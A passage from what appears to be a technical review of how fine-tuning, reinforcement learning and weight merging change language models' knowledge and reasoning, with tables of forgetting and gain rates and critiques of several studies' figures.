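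In the paper's example with the same two accuracies, correction reduces forgetting from 10% to "about 6%", but the paper's formula gives 8%. The paper also describes the corrected measure as a fraction of what the model knew before. The formula actually divides by all questions, so the percentages below are shares of all questions.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence, when the child probably also doesn't know many of the answers the parent doesn't know. Suppose an unchanged model takes the same four-option test twice, scoring 80% and guessing afresh each time. It doesn't know 26.7% of the answers, and on each of those it has a 3/16 chance of guessing correctly the first time and wrongly the second, so about 5% of questions would look forgotten. The formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points, which leaves 3.7% false forgetting and the same amount of false backward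 transfer.

The error seems to be smaller in practice, judging by results from INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changed the model little. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%, whereas fresh guessing on four-option questions would have produced about 3% of each. Models therefore seem to repeat many of their guesses. Weaker models guess more often, though, so changes of two or three points in a small model could still be noise.

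### Losses and gains at each stage of training

Every model could write up to 32,768 tokens, except the Qwen2.5-Math models, which have a limit of about 4,000. Assistants reasoned in writing and then gave the letter of their answer on the last line. Prompts for base models began with a few examples to show the format. On MMLU those examples contained no reasoning, so comparing a base model with its assistant also compares direct answers with reasoned ones.

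The table gives corrected results for a selection of the pairs.

| Stage | Parent | Child | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
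| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Light reasoning training of an assistant | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Light reasoning training of an assistant | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Heavy reasoning training of an assistant | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
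| Heavy reasoning training of an assistant | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting of between 10% and 20% moderate. Most of these results are low by that standard, and milder than many earlier experiments on forgetting had suggested. But an average hides most of the change. From Qwen2.5-7B to its Coder version, the average score drops by only 1.4 points, although almost 14% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

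The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best evidence that continued pretraining can remove factual knowledge. Both are base models and were tested on MMLU with the same kind of prompt. In the liberal arts group (MMLU subjects such as history, law and geography), the Math model's forgetting amounted to 20.0% of questions and its gains to 1.6%. The general model's accuracy on this group was 74.2% after correction for guessing, so the Math model lost more than a quarter of that knowledge. The Coder model's forgetting was only 7.0%.

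Light reasoning training caused little forgetting, and less in larger models. The s1.1 models forgot 7.7% at 7 billion weights, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues report that larger models also forget less during continued pretraining, but the Coder models show no clear trend, with 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% forgotten from the smallest model to the largest.

They found no single factor that explained the results of heavy reasoning training. A broad mix of data seemed to help, since the OpenThinker models generally forgot less than the Nemotron models, which were trained on code. OpenMath2 had the worst result, with 28.8% forgotten and 4.2% gained. The paper lists it among models that started from an assistant, but the starting scores in its row are those of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, so its result gives little evidence of how heavy training affects an assistant.

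### What the 14-billion-weight model lost

Instruction tuning affected Qwen2.5-14B very differently depending on the kind of question. In the next table, "known" means the share of correct answers after removing the estimated lucky guesses.

| Group of questions | Known by base (%) | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) | Known by Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.9 | 23.4 | 5.1 | 57.9 |
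| Culture | 76.4 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 63.7 |
| Language | 59.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 73.8 |
| Logic | 65.3 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 75.6 |
| Liberal arts | 78.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 78.9 |
| Science and technology | 65.2 | 4.5 | 10.4 | 73.0 |
| Common sense | 75.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 82.1 |
| All groups | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 71.3 |

The overall score rose by 1.6 points after instruction tuning, but the model lost 23.4% in the knowledge group and only 4.5% in science and technology. This seems to contradict the common view that knowledge survives post-training.

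The group's name is misleading, however. It contains two general-knowledge subjects from MMLU, but also MCTest, a reading comprehension test, and a BBH task about counting objects. The culture group consists of just two BBH tasks, one on judging statements about sport and one on recommending films. History, medicine and physics are in the liberal arts and science groups, where the model forgot about 5% or less. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests by their patterns of forgetting, which tends to exaggerate the differences between groups.

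The 14-billion-weight base model also scored unusually high on the knowledge group, at 76.9% compared with 69.4% for the 32-billion-weight base model. Forgetting in its Coder version was 13.7% on this group, far more than the 6.0% at 7 billion weights and 3.8% at 32 billion. Some of this large loss may therefore reflect the high starting score, which no other general Qwen2.5 base model in the study reached.

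Much of the loss was also reversible. The s1.1 training used a small set of reasoning examples and raised the assistant's score on the knowledge group from 57.9% to 69.0%. So few examples probably did not teach the assistant that many missing facts. They more likely changed how it worked towards an answer, which would mean it still had most of the knowledge that its lower score suggested it had lost.

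The liberal arts row is a better example of a stable score that hides change. The total moved by only 0.3 points, but the model lost correct answers on 5.3% of questions and gained them on 5.6%. If both models didn't know the answers to the same questions and guessed independently, chance would account for about three points of each figure. The nearly unchanged INTELLECT-2 showed only 1.2% in this group, so some real gains and losses are likely, though probably fewer than the figures suggest.

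### Answers the marking program could not read

Harmon and colleagues inspected individual answers and traced several of the largest losses to format. Coder base models sometimes followed an answer with program code or placed the answer inside it. Forgetting appeared large when the team gave these models the plain chat prompts meant for assistants. It was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples, although the weights were the same.

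Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgot 21.4% relative to its base model, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Models trained to reason about code gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers, and some put their answers inside Python code. These answers count as forgotten even if they are right.

The paper therefore says that it measures which answers the model no longer gives, and acknowledges that the model may still have the knowledge. A gain may not reflect new knowledge either. Harmon and colleagues think instruction tuning improved many scores by making existing knowledge easier to reach with a plain question.

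This means the knowledge scores also depend on how well a model follows instructions. Comparing models question by question identifies the answers that someone should read, but it does not remove this problem.

### Merging with the earlier checkpoint

If training makes a model forget, averaging its weights with those of the earlier model might bring the answers back. Harmon and colleagues tried this with

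θ(merged) = α × θ(before) + (1 − α) × θ(after),

where θ stands for all the weights and α is the share given to the earlier model. They also tried spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

The best result came from merging Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker-7B, the reasoning model made from it. On MMLU, the corrected scores were 66.1% for Qwen, 60.0% for OpenThinker, and 67.3% for a merge with 80% of the weight on Qwen. Compared with OpenThinker, the merge gained correct answers on 12.1% of the questions and lost them on 6.6%. It scored slightly higher than both parents but still lost some of each parent's correct answers.

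Merging the same assistant with OpenThinker3-7B failed badly. Relative to the assistant, the merged models lost correct answers on 26% to 34% of the questions and gained them on about 2%. They often repeated words or phrases without ever giving a final answer, so the test could not measure their knowledge. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training had moved the weights too far for a simple average to work.

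They report another failure, for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in which every mixture lost more than it gained relative to the general base model. That result is hard to use because it is unclear which models the team compared. The starting scores in the appendix almost exactly match those of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its Instruct version, not those of the two models in the table headings.

Two or three pairs of models are too few to show whether merging reduces forgetting, and other studies combine more models or use more elaborate methods. But these results show that a merged model can have a higher average score than both parents and still miss some questions that a parent answered correctly.

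### How much domain training adds

Developers accept some forgetting because they expect new knowledge in return, but they don't always get it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored slightly lower than its general parent on Harmon and colleagues' group of mathematics questions, 43.1% against 47.3%, despite training on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text. Those questions are multiple-choice, and base models had to answer the ones from MMLU without working through them first. The same training had raised the score on the written MATH test.

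The most evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen assistants, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then merged each one with its original using SLERP. They tested 18 checkpoints of each on medical exam questions and used another language model to compare their free-text answers with the original's.

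Preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but ratings of factual accuracy rose for longer, especially in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. A model can therefore sound like a specialist before it has learned much. Preference reached the 90% mark before exam accuracy in five of the six models that allowed the comparison, but with so few models the difference in speed falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

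The gains in exam accuracy were modest and uneven, and clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and the smallest Qwen3 model. Qwen3-8B barely improved, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored slightly lower than before. Doll and colleagues suggest that developers may do better by supplying the model with medical sources when factual precision matters most.

They also ran general tests in German. The table shows four of the eight models, with GSM8K as a test of school mathematics.

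| Model | MMLU: original | After medical text | After merging | GSM8K: original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Doll and colleagues conclude that no catastrophic forgetting occurred, because every merged model matched or beat its original on average. (The paper prints an average of 41.8 for the original Qwen2.5-3B, but the scores in that row average 50.2.) Before merging, seven of the eight models scored lower on GSM8K than their originals, while MMLU scores changed by less than three points in all of them. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, gained almost 15 points on GSM8K after training on medical text, which suggests that its original score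 understated its ability in German. All these scores are averages, so they don't show how many general facts each model lost while gaining others.

Comparisons of finished medical models with their general parents mostly find an improvement. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a large set of medical tests and ranked them by win rate, a measure of how well each does against the others. Google's MedGemma beat the general Gemma 3 by 0.378 to 0.321 at 4 billion weights and by 0.502 to 0.461 at 27 billion. They also report that AntAngelMed beat its parent, Ling Flash 2.0, by 0.552 to 0.517, but another table lists the two at 0.489 and 0.487.

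The comparison leaves out older medical models, which Warner and colleagues considered severely outdated, so it covers only a recent and perhaps stronger selection. In early trials, medical models were more likely than general ones to lose points for correct answers because they ignored the required format. The team therefore wrote a marking program that accepts either the letter or the text of an option. Stricter marking would have made medical training look less useful than it was.

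Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested the small Gemma and MedGemma models three times each on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma, for a net gain of about 87 questions. MedGemma could have correctly answered 87 questions that Gemma got wrong and lost none that Gemma got right, or it could have gained 200 and lost 113. The difference might matter to a hospital choosing between the models.

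The advantage also depends on the material the model is given. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but the two did not differ significantly when both were given source material. Buskila, by contrast, found that supplying medical passages did not significantly help either model on exam questions. The difference is probably partly due to how useful the passages were for each task.

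A better parent can matter more than domain training. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B by about 17% and 20% relative to their parents. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average.

Evidence from law and finance is thinner. Doll and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 base models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialised models had better perplexity than the general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Perplexity measures how much probability a model assigns to the right text, not the share of questions it answers correctly.

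### A tool-use fine-tune that lowered general scores

Training on far less data can do more harm than training on billions of tokens of medical text. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) taught two assistants to plan how to use a fixed set of industrial software tools without seeing the tools' descriptions. They used about 1,700 examples and QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

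After training, the models planned better than an untrained model that was given the descriptions. But their accuracy fell on 100 general multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, from 84% to 67% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 75% to 46% for Qwen3-4B.

The team found that Gemma forgot the answers to 21 questions and learned the answers to 4. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand cases, so the fall is hard to dismiss as noise even though the test was short. Correcting for guessing changes little, reducing forgetting to about 19% and gains to about 2%. These rates are similar to the Nemotron code model's 17.7% and 6.7%.

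In both cases, the models were trained on a narrow task and tested on written answers. Nearly all of Shemla and colleagues' training examples teach the model about the tools or end in a structured plan with fields for the task, tool and arguments. The team mixed in no general questions to preserve other behaviour. In the test, the models had to reason in at most 512 tokens and choose a letter. Another language model then read the whole response and judged the final answer. This judge could handle unusual formatting, but not a response that ran out of tokens or never chose an option.

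The models may also have become worse at answering. Qwen3 fell to 27% on HellaSwag and 25% on logical fallacies, about the level of guessing, although the second figure comes from only eight questions. Lower precision does not explain Gemma's loss, because the original model scored 87% at the same reduced precision. Training a smaller correction, at rank 8 instead of rank 32, raised the score only from 67% to 69%.

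Qwen3's larger fall may be related to the relative size of its correction, which at the same rank contained 1.62% as many weights as the model, compared with 0.63% for Gemma. Shemla and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and most of their results come from single training runs.

Harmon and colleagues probably found milder results partly because most of their models came from developers who could compare many versions and publish one that held up on standard tests. A team that fine-tunes a small model once for its own tools has no other versions to choose from. Scoring Shemla and colleagues' models by likelihood on the same 100 questions would show how much of the loss comes from having to write out an answer.

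## Which kinds of reasoning carry over

A "reasoning" score can measure at least three things: making several deductions from a short text or story, as in MuSR and BBH; producing worked solutions in mathematics and programming, which post-training improves a great deal; and reasoning models' habit of writing out their working before they answer. A fine-tuned or merged model may keep some of these and lose others. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages halved its MATH score but left its MuSR score almost unchanged, although the two tests also differ in how they are marked and in how much post-training had raised their scores.

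### Arithmetic and logic after training on human choices

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained base models to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. These models had not been post-trained, so they had no abilities from post-training to lose. The data contain 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, written out as text. Each example describes what a participant saw on every trial and how they responded, often with a single key press. Only the responses counted towards the loss. Oh and Gobet used LoRA and made one pass through the data.

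The table shows the change in points on five tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | Llama 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −25* | −15* | −5 | −17* | −12* | −5* | 0 | −10* |
| Planning (mean of 14 tasks) | −4* | −7* | −5* | −6* | −5* | −15* | −2 | −3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
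| ARC (school science) | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | −9 | −5 | −6 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −5 | +1 |

GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of the eight models, while LogiQA scores did not change significantly in any. Mathematical ability can therefore be fragile even in a model without post-training. When the model learned the skill may still matter, since a base model can learn much of its mathematics late in pretraining.

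The one-key training responses may also have shortened the models' written solutions, as brief answers did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because six models also scored lower on the planning questions, which are yes-no or multiple-choice. The smaller tests are also too imprecise to rule out moderate losses of knowledge. Even a nine-point fall on MMLU was not statistically significant.

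Oh and Gobet suggest that small models lack the capacity to hold both the old skill and the new one. The GSM8K results only partly support this. The smallest Qwen3 model lost the most, but the 8B model lost over three times as much as the 4B model, and the 3B Llama lost nothing.

Training on facts can have a similar effect. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) compares several ways of teaching a Llama model new information. Most lowered its GSM8K score significantly, but its scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell only slightly. Teaching the facts through instructions barely lowered the GSM8K score, so the loss depended on how the facts were taught, not just on the facts themselves.

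A fine-tuned model can answer some mathematics questions that its parent got wrong, even when its overall score is lower. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on synthetic data lowered its MATH score from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% went from wrong to right.

### Accuracy can rise while written reasoning disappears

A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes between two markers before its answer. Most fine-tuning data contain answers without traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on such data affects four reasoning models: Llama-R1-8B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output; Nemotron-7B, which descends from Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-8B; and Olmo-3-7B.

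Each model was trained with LoRA on 2,674 chemistry questions, three times over. The training answers explain the solution and then state it, but have no reasoning trace. Qwen3's standard format inserts an empty trace, with the closing marker straight after the opening one. Because these markers count towards the loss, the model learns to close its trace as soon as it opens it. The standard formats of the other three models leave the trace out.

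The team also tried three remedies:

- Masking keeps the empty trace in the training text but excludes it from the loss, so the model gets no practice at writing one.
- Response-only training excludes the prompt from the loss as well.
- Distillation fills the gap with traces by GPT-5-mini, which wrote them after seeing the question and its correct answer.

Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is accuracy on new chemistry questions, and the second is the share of responses with a valid trace, meaning one that is complete, not empty and separate from the answer.

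| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-R1-8B | Nemotron-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9 / 73.0 | 32.4 / 57.4 | 34.0 / 73.0 | 23.8 / 83.6 |
| Standard format | 54.1 / 0.0 | 54.5 / 0.2 | 53.5 / 0.0 | 19.9 / 59.2 |
| Masking | 42.8 / 81.4 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 44.3 / 75.4 | 20.7 / 61.9 |
| Response-only | 45.1 / 83.0 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 50.0 / 82.0 | 31.8 / 71.3 |
| Distillation | 50.8 / 99.2 | 55.3 / 98.2 | 44.7 / 97.9 | 10.9 / 23.6 |

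In three of the models, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 20 points or more but removed the traces. Accuracy alone would not have shown this loss.

Part of Qwen3's gain has little to do with chemistry. Before fine-tuning, 27% of its responses never finished and scored zero. It answered 39.6% of the rest correctly. If it had finished every response at that accuracy, its score would have risen to about 40%. That increase is over two-fifths of its total gain.

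The loss is also narrower than "the model stopped reasoning". The training answers include explanations, so a model without a trace could still work through the problem in its visible answer. Results on GSM8K suggest that this worked well. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3's score there fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. It wrote a valid trace for 60% of the questions and got 98% of those right. Another 22% had an empty trace, and 18% had a trace that broke off. If the broken-off responses all scored zero, as they did before fine-tuning, the model must have answered about 93% of the questions with empty traces correctly. Nearly all the loss therefore came from reasoning that the model started and did not finish. (It may have skipped the trace mostly on easier questions, so this doesn't show that traces are useless.)

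Llama-R1-8B did get worse at reasoning. On GSM8K questions where it still wrote a valid trace, its accuracy fell from 89% to 76%.

How far the damage spread depended on the model. Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces for chemistry but kept them for 99% of GSM8K questions. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code instead, it collapsed most clearly in the subject it was trained on. This effect was narrower than the one Shi and colleagues found, where training on brief factual answers shortened replies to almost every kind of request.

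None of the remedies is reliable. Masking preserved most of Qwen3's traces but lowered chemistry accuracy by 11 points. Distillation worked well for two models but was the worst choice for Olmo, whose share of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%. Olmo's traces there mostly stopped early rather than running out of space, and Twist and colleagues could not establish why.

A formatting detail in Qwen3's training data had a surprisingly large effect on school mathematics. When the team left out the trace instead of inserting an empty one, the GSM8K score was 96.3% instead of 79.5%, while chemistry accuracy was about the same (52.3%). The two resulting models had the same parent and were trained on the same questions and answers. A lineage record would not normally mention how the missing trace was formatted.

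### How much the base model could already do

The opposite problem arises when a derivative scores far above its base model, because the base model may have had more of the ability than its score suggested. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to correct for this by giving every model some practice at the task before testing it.

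The model first trains with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer.

In published scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fine-tuned versions averaged 27 points above the base model. The gap nearly disappeared after all the models were given practice. The initial gap was even larger for a smaller Llama model, whose base version scored 0.6% on a 500-question sample of MATH, while its fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

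A base model cannot learn much mathematics from a single worked example, so some of the original gap must have come from unfamiliarity. But the second stage is 300 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training many of the fine-tuned models had received, so the result might show either that the base model already had the ability or that it can acquire it quickly. In a separate check, models that practised on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, which rules out memorised answers but leaves both explanations possible.

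Majority voting also needs a model that is already right fairly often. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained without the first stage on a set of clinical cases, it learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses.

The comparison also mixes testing conditions. The scores before practice came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. That limit should hurt models that reason at length, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's solutions, still kept a consistent lead. Of the results here, that lead is the most likely to reflect reasoning that the base model did not have.

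In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report that base models beat their own instruct versions. They gave each model 20 attempts at every GSM8K question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the questions, about 33 percentage points more than the instruct version. With eight worked examples, the base version solved 95.4% and the instruct version 91.5%.

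The instruct model had not lost its ability to do arithmetic, since a few examples restored its performance. The gap also depends on how the answers were generated and marked. Base models used a search that starts each attempt with a different first word, while instruct models sampled at random, so the base models' attempts may have been more varied. On the 500 MATH questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruct version with one marking program and 0.8 points higher with another.

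The team found that base models scored higher in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. However, the two largest gaps depend on the base scores for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which are identical in six of the seven categories. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely, so this is probably a copying error.

### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

Testing with many attempts is also central to a debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

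pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful for a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems overall.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their study as showing that RLVR often improved pass@1 without expanding the range of problems the base model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range. GRPO illustrates the mechanism. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can therefore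 only reinforce solutions that the model already finds at least occasionally.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion. It tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that some became solvable during training. This is weak evidence on its own, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would solve some of these problems on a second run without any training.

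A second experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty. Training only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Training on problems with higher initial success rates could lower pass@256. The decline that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore come from too much training on problems the model could already solve.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, which then combine into solutions that the base model never produced. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 40% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost always all fail. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, using only steps that the base model could already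 do.

Evidence from models' internal representations supports the more modest view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect depends on difficulty. Reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and may add new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

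The difference matters little for predicting a derivative's score. Even if the parent could already solve a problem in one attempt out of 50, its ordinary test score would not show it.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than SFT

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what a model already does, it should disturb the model's other abilities less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this on four Llama and Qwen2.5 assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each assistant on one of three tasks (IFEval, MMLU or an arithmetic game called Countdown) and measured the average drop in its scores on the other two tasks, MATH and two safety tests.

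One study compared three kinds of training: SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct; SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training; and GRPO. Both kinds of SFT improved the target task but lowered scores on the other tasks, while GRPO made comparable gains without noticeable drops. SFT gained more than GRPO only on instruction following, where it also caused larger drops on the other tasks.

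The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives some intuition. Let π₀ be the starting model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x, and let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Right answers gain probability and wrong ones lose it, but the right answers keep their proportions. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers 60%. With a small β, the ideal model gives the two solutions 75% and 25% of the time. It still prefers the first by three to one. SFT on another model's answers would teach it that model's preferences as well.

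Chen and colleagues give a second explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), which penalises the model wherever the target has probability and the model has little. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), which penalises the model for answers that the target would not give. They simulated both with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge while learning the new task, and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the model had two curves, SFT still lost 0.12, while reinforcement learning kept the old curve largely intact. The simulation therefore supports reinforcement learning only if a language model resembles the two-curve case, which is plausible but which the simulation cannot show.

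The more convincing evidence comes from changing one part of the training at a time. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The source of the data mattered more. SFT on answers that the model generated anew at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting, while using the starting model's answers throughout did not prevent it. This agrees with the replay experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which a model's own answers protected it better than answers from another source.

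Chen and colleagues may have used higher learning rates than necessary for their SFT runs. Their default was 10⁻⁴ and their lower setting was 10⁻⁵, while Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and much less at 10⁻⁶. Part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning could therefore come from a difference in step size, although learning rates do not transfer exactly between set-ups and the runs at 10⁻⁵ already failed to match GRPO on the target task.

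In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a simpler rule: forgetting depends on how far a model's predictions drift from their starting point, whatever the training method. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the evidence came from a small network trained on a task like recognising handwritten digits. In their own experiments, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a mixed link between drift and forgetting, which neither confirms nor rejects the rule.

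Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities a model already had. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 4.6 points in Qwen3-8B and 5.1 in GPT-OSS-20B, but raised them by 2.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper calls the drops modest, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about as much on the same test from SFT on news passages. In *What Broke & Why*, full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning halved a model's competition mathematics score.

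*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning in one subject after another. According to the paper, forgetting is likely when two stages reward opposite behaviour on similar prompts, such as brief answers in one and detailed working in the other. The developers put instruction following before mathematics and code so that general training would not overwrite the specialised skills. That order makes sense only if instruction following can survive the later stages.

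### What reasoning training costs in instruction following

It is less certain whether instruction following survives training for long reasoning. Fu and colleagues created the MathIF benchmark in 2025 to test whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems, and reported that such training often made them worse at it. A long solution gives a model more chances to break a constraint and puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. In DeepSeek-R1's first training stage, a correct solution that ignored a requested word limit would also earn full reward.

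*ReasonIF* (2025) distinguishes following instructions in the final answer from following them in the reasoning trace. Many reasoning models appeared to follow instructions in their answers but broke them in their traces. DeepSeek-R1, for example, exceeded a word limit on its reasoning but still got the right answer. These failures are not evidence that reasoning training destroyed an ability, because an ordinary assistant has no separate trace and so could not have passed on the skill of controlling one. Comparing a parent and its reasoning child on the same constraints in the final answer would measure any loss in instruction following.

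Later work suggests that the two abilities can coexist. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes Qwen3-32B models trained to follow instructions about their own reasoning. The version that did this best on the main benchmark also did it on new prompts, and it scored close to its parent on IMO-AnswerBench, a test of olympiad mathematics. Another version was better at following kinds of instructions that were absent from the training data.

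## How weight averaging combines models and when abilities survive it

A merged model can only recombine what its parents learned. Tamura and colleagues' lineage averaging predicts a merged model's score on any test as the mean of its parents' scores. A looser rule is that the score will fall between theirs. Whether either rule works depends on what averaging does to the weights and on how compatible the parents are.

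### What averaging does to each parent's changes

Linear averaging takes the mean of each weight across n parents:

θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n.

If all the parents started from the same model θ₀, each has a task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which records how fine-tuning changed its weights. The average can then be rewritten as

θ(merged) = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n,

so the merge contains one nth of each parent's changes. A model with only two weights shows the consequences.

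| Invented example | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
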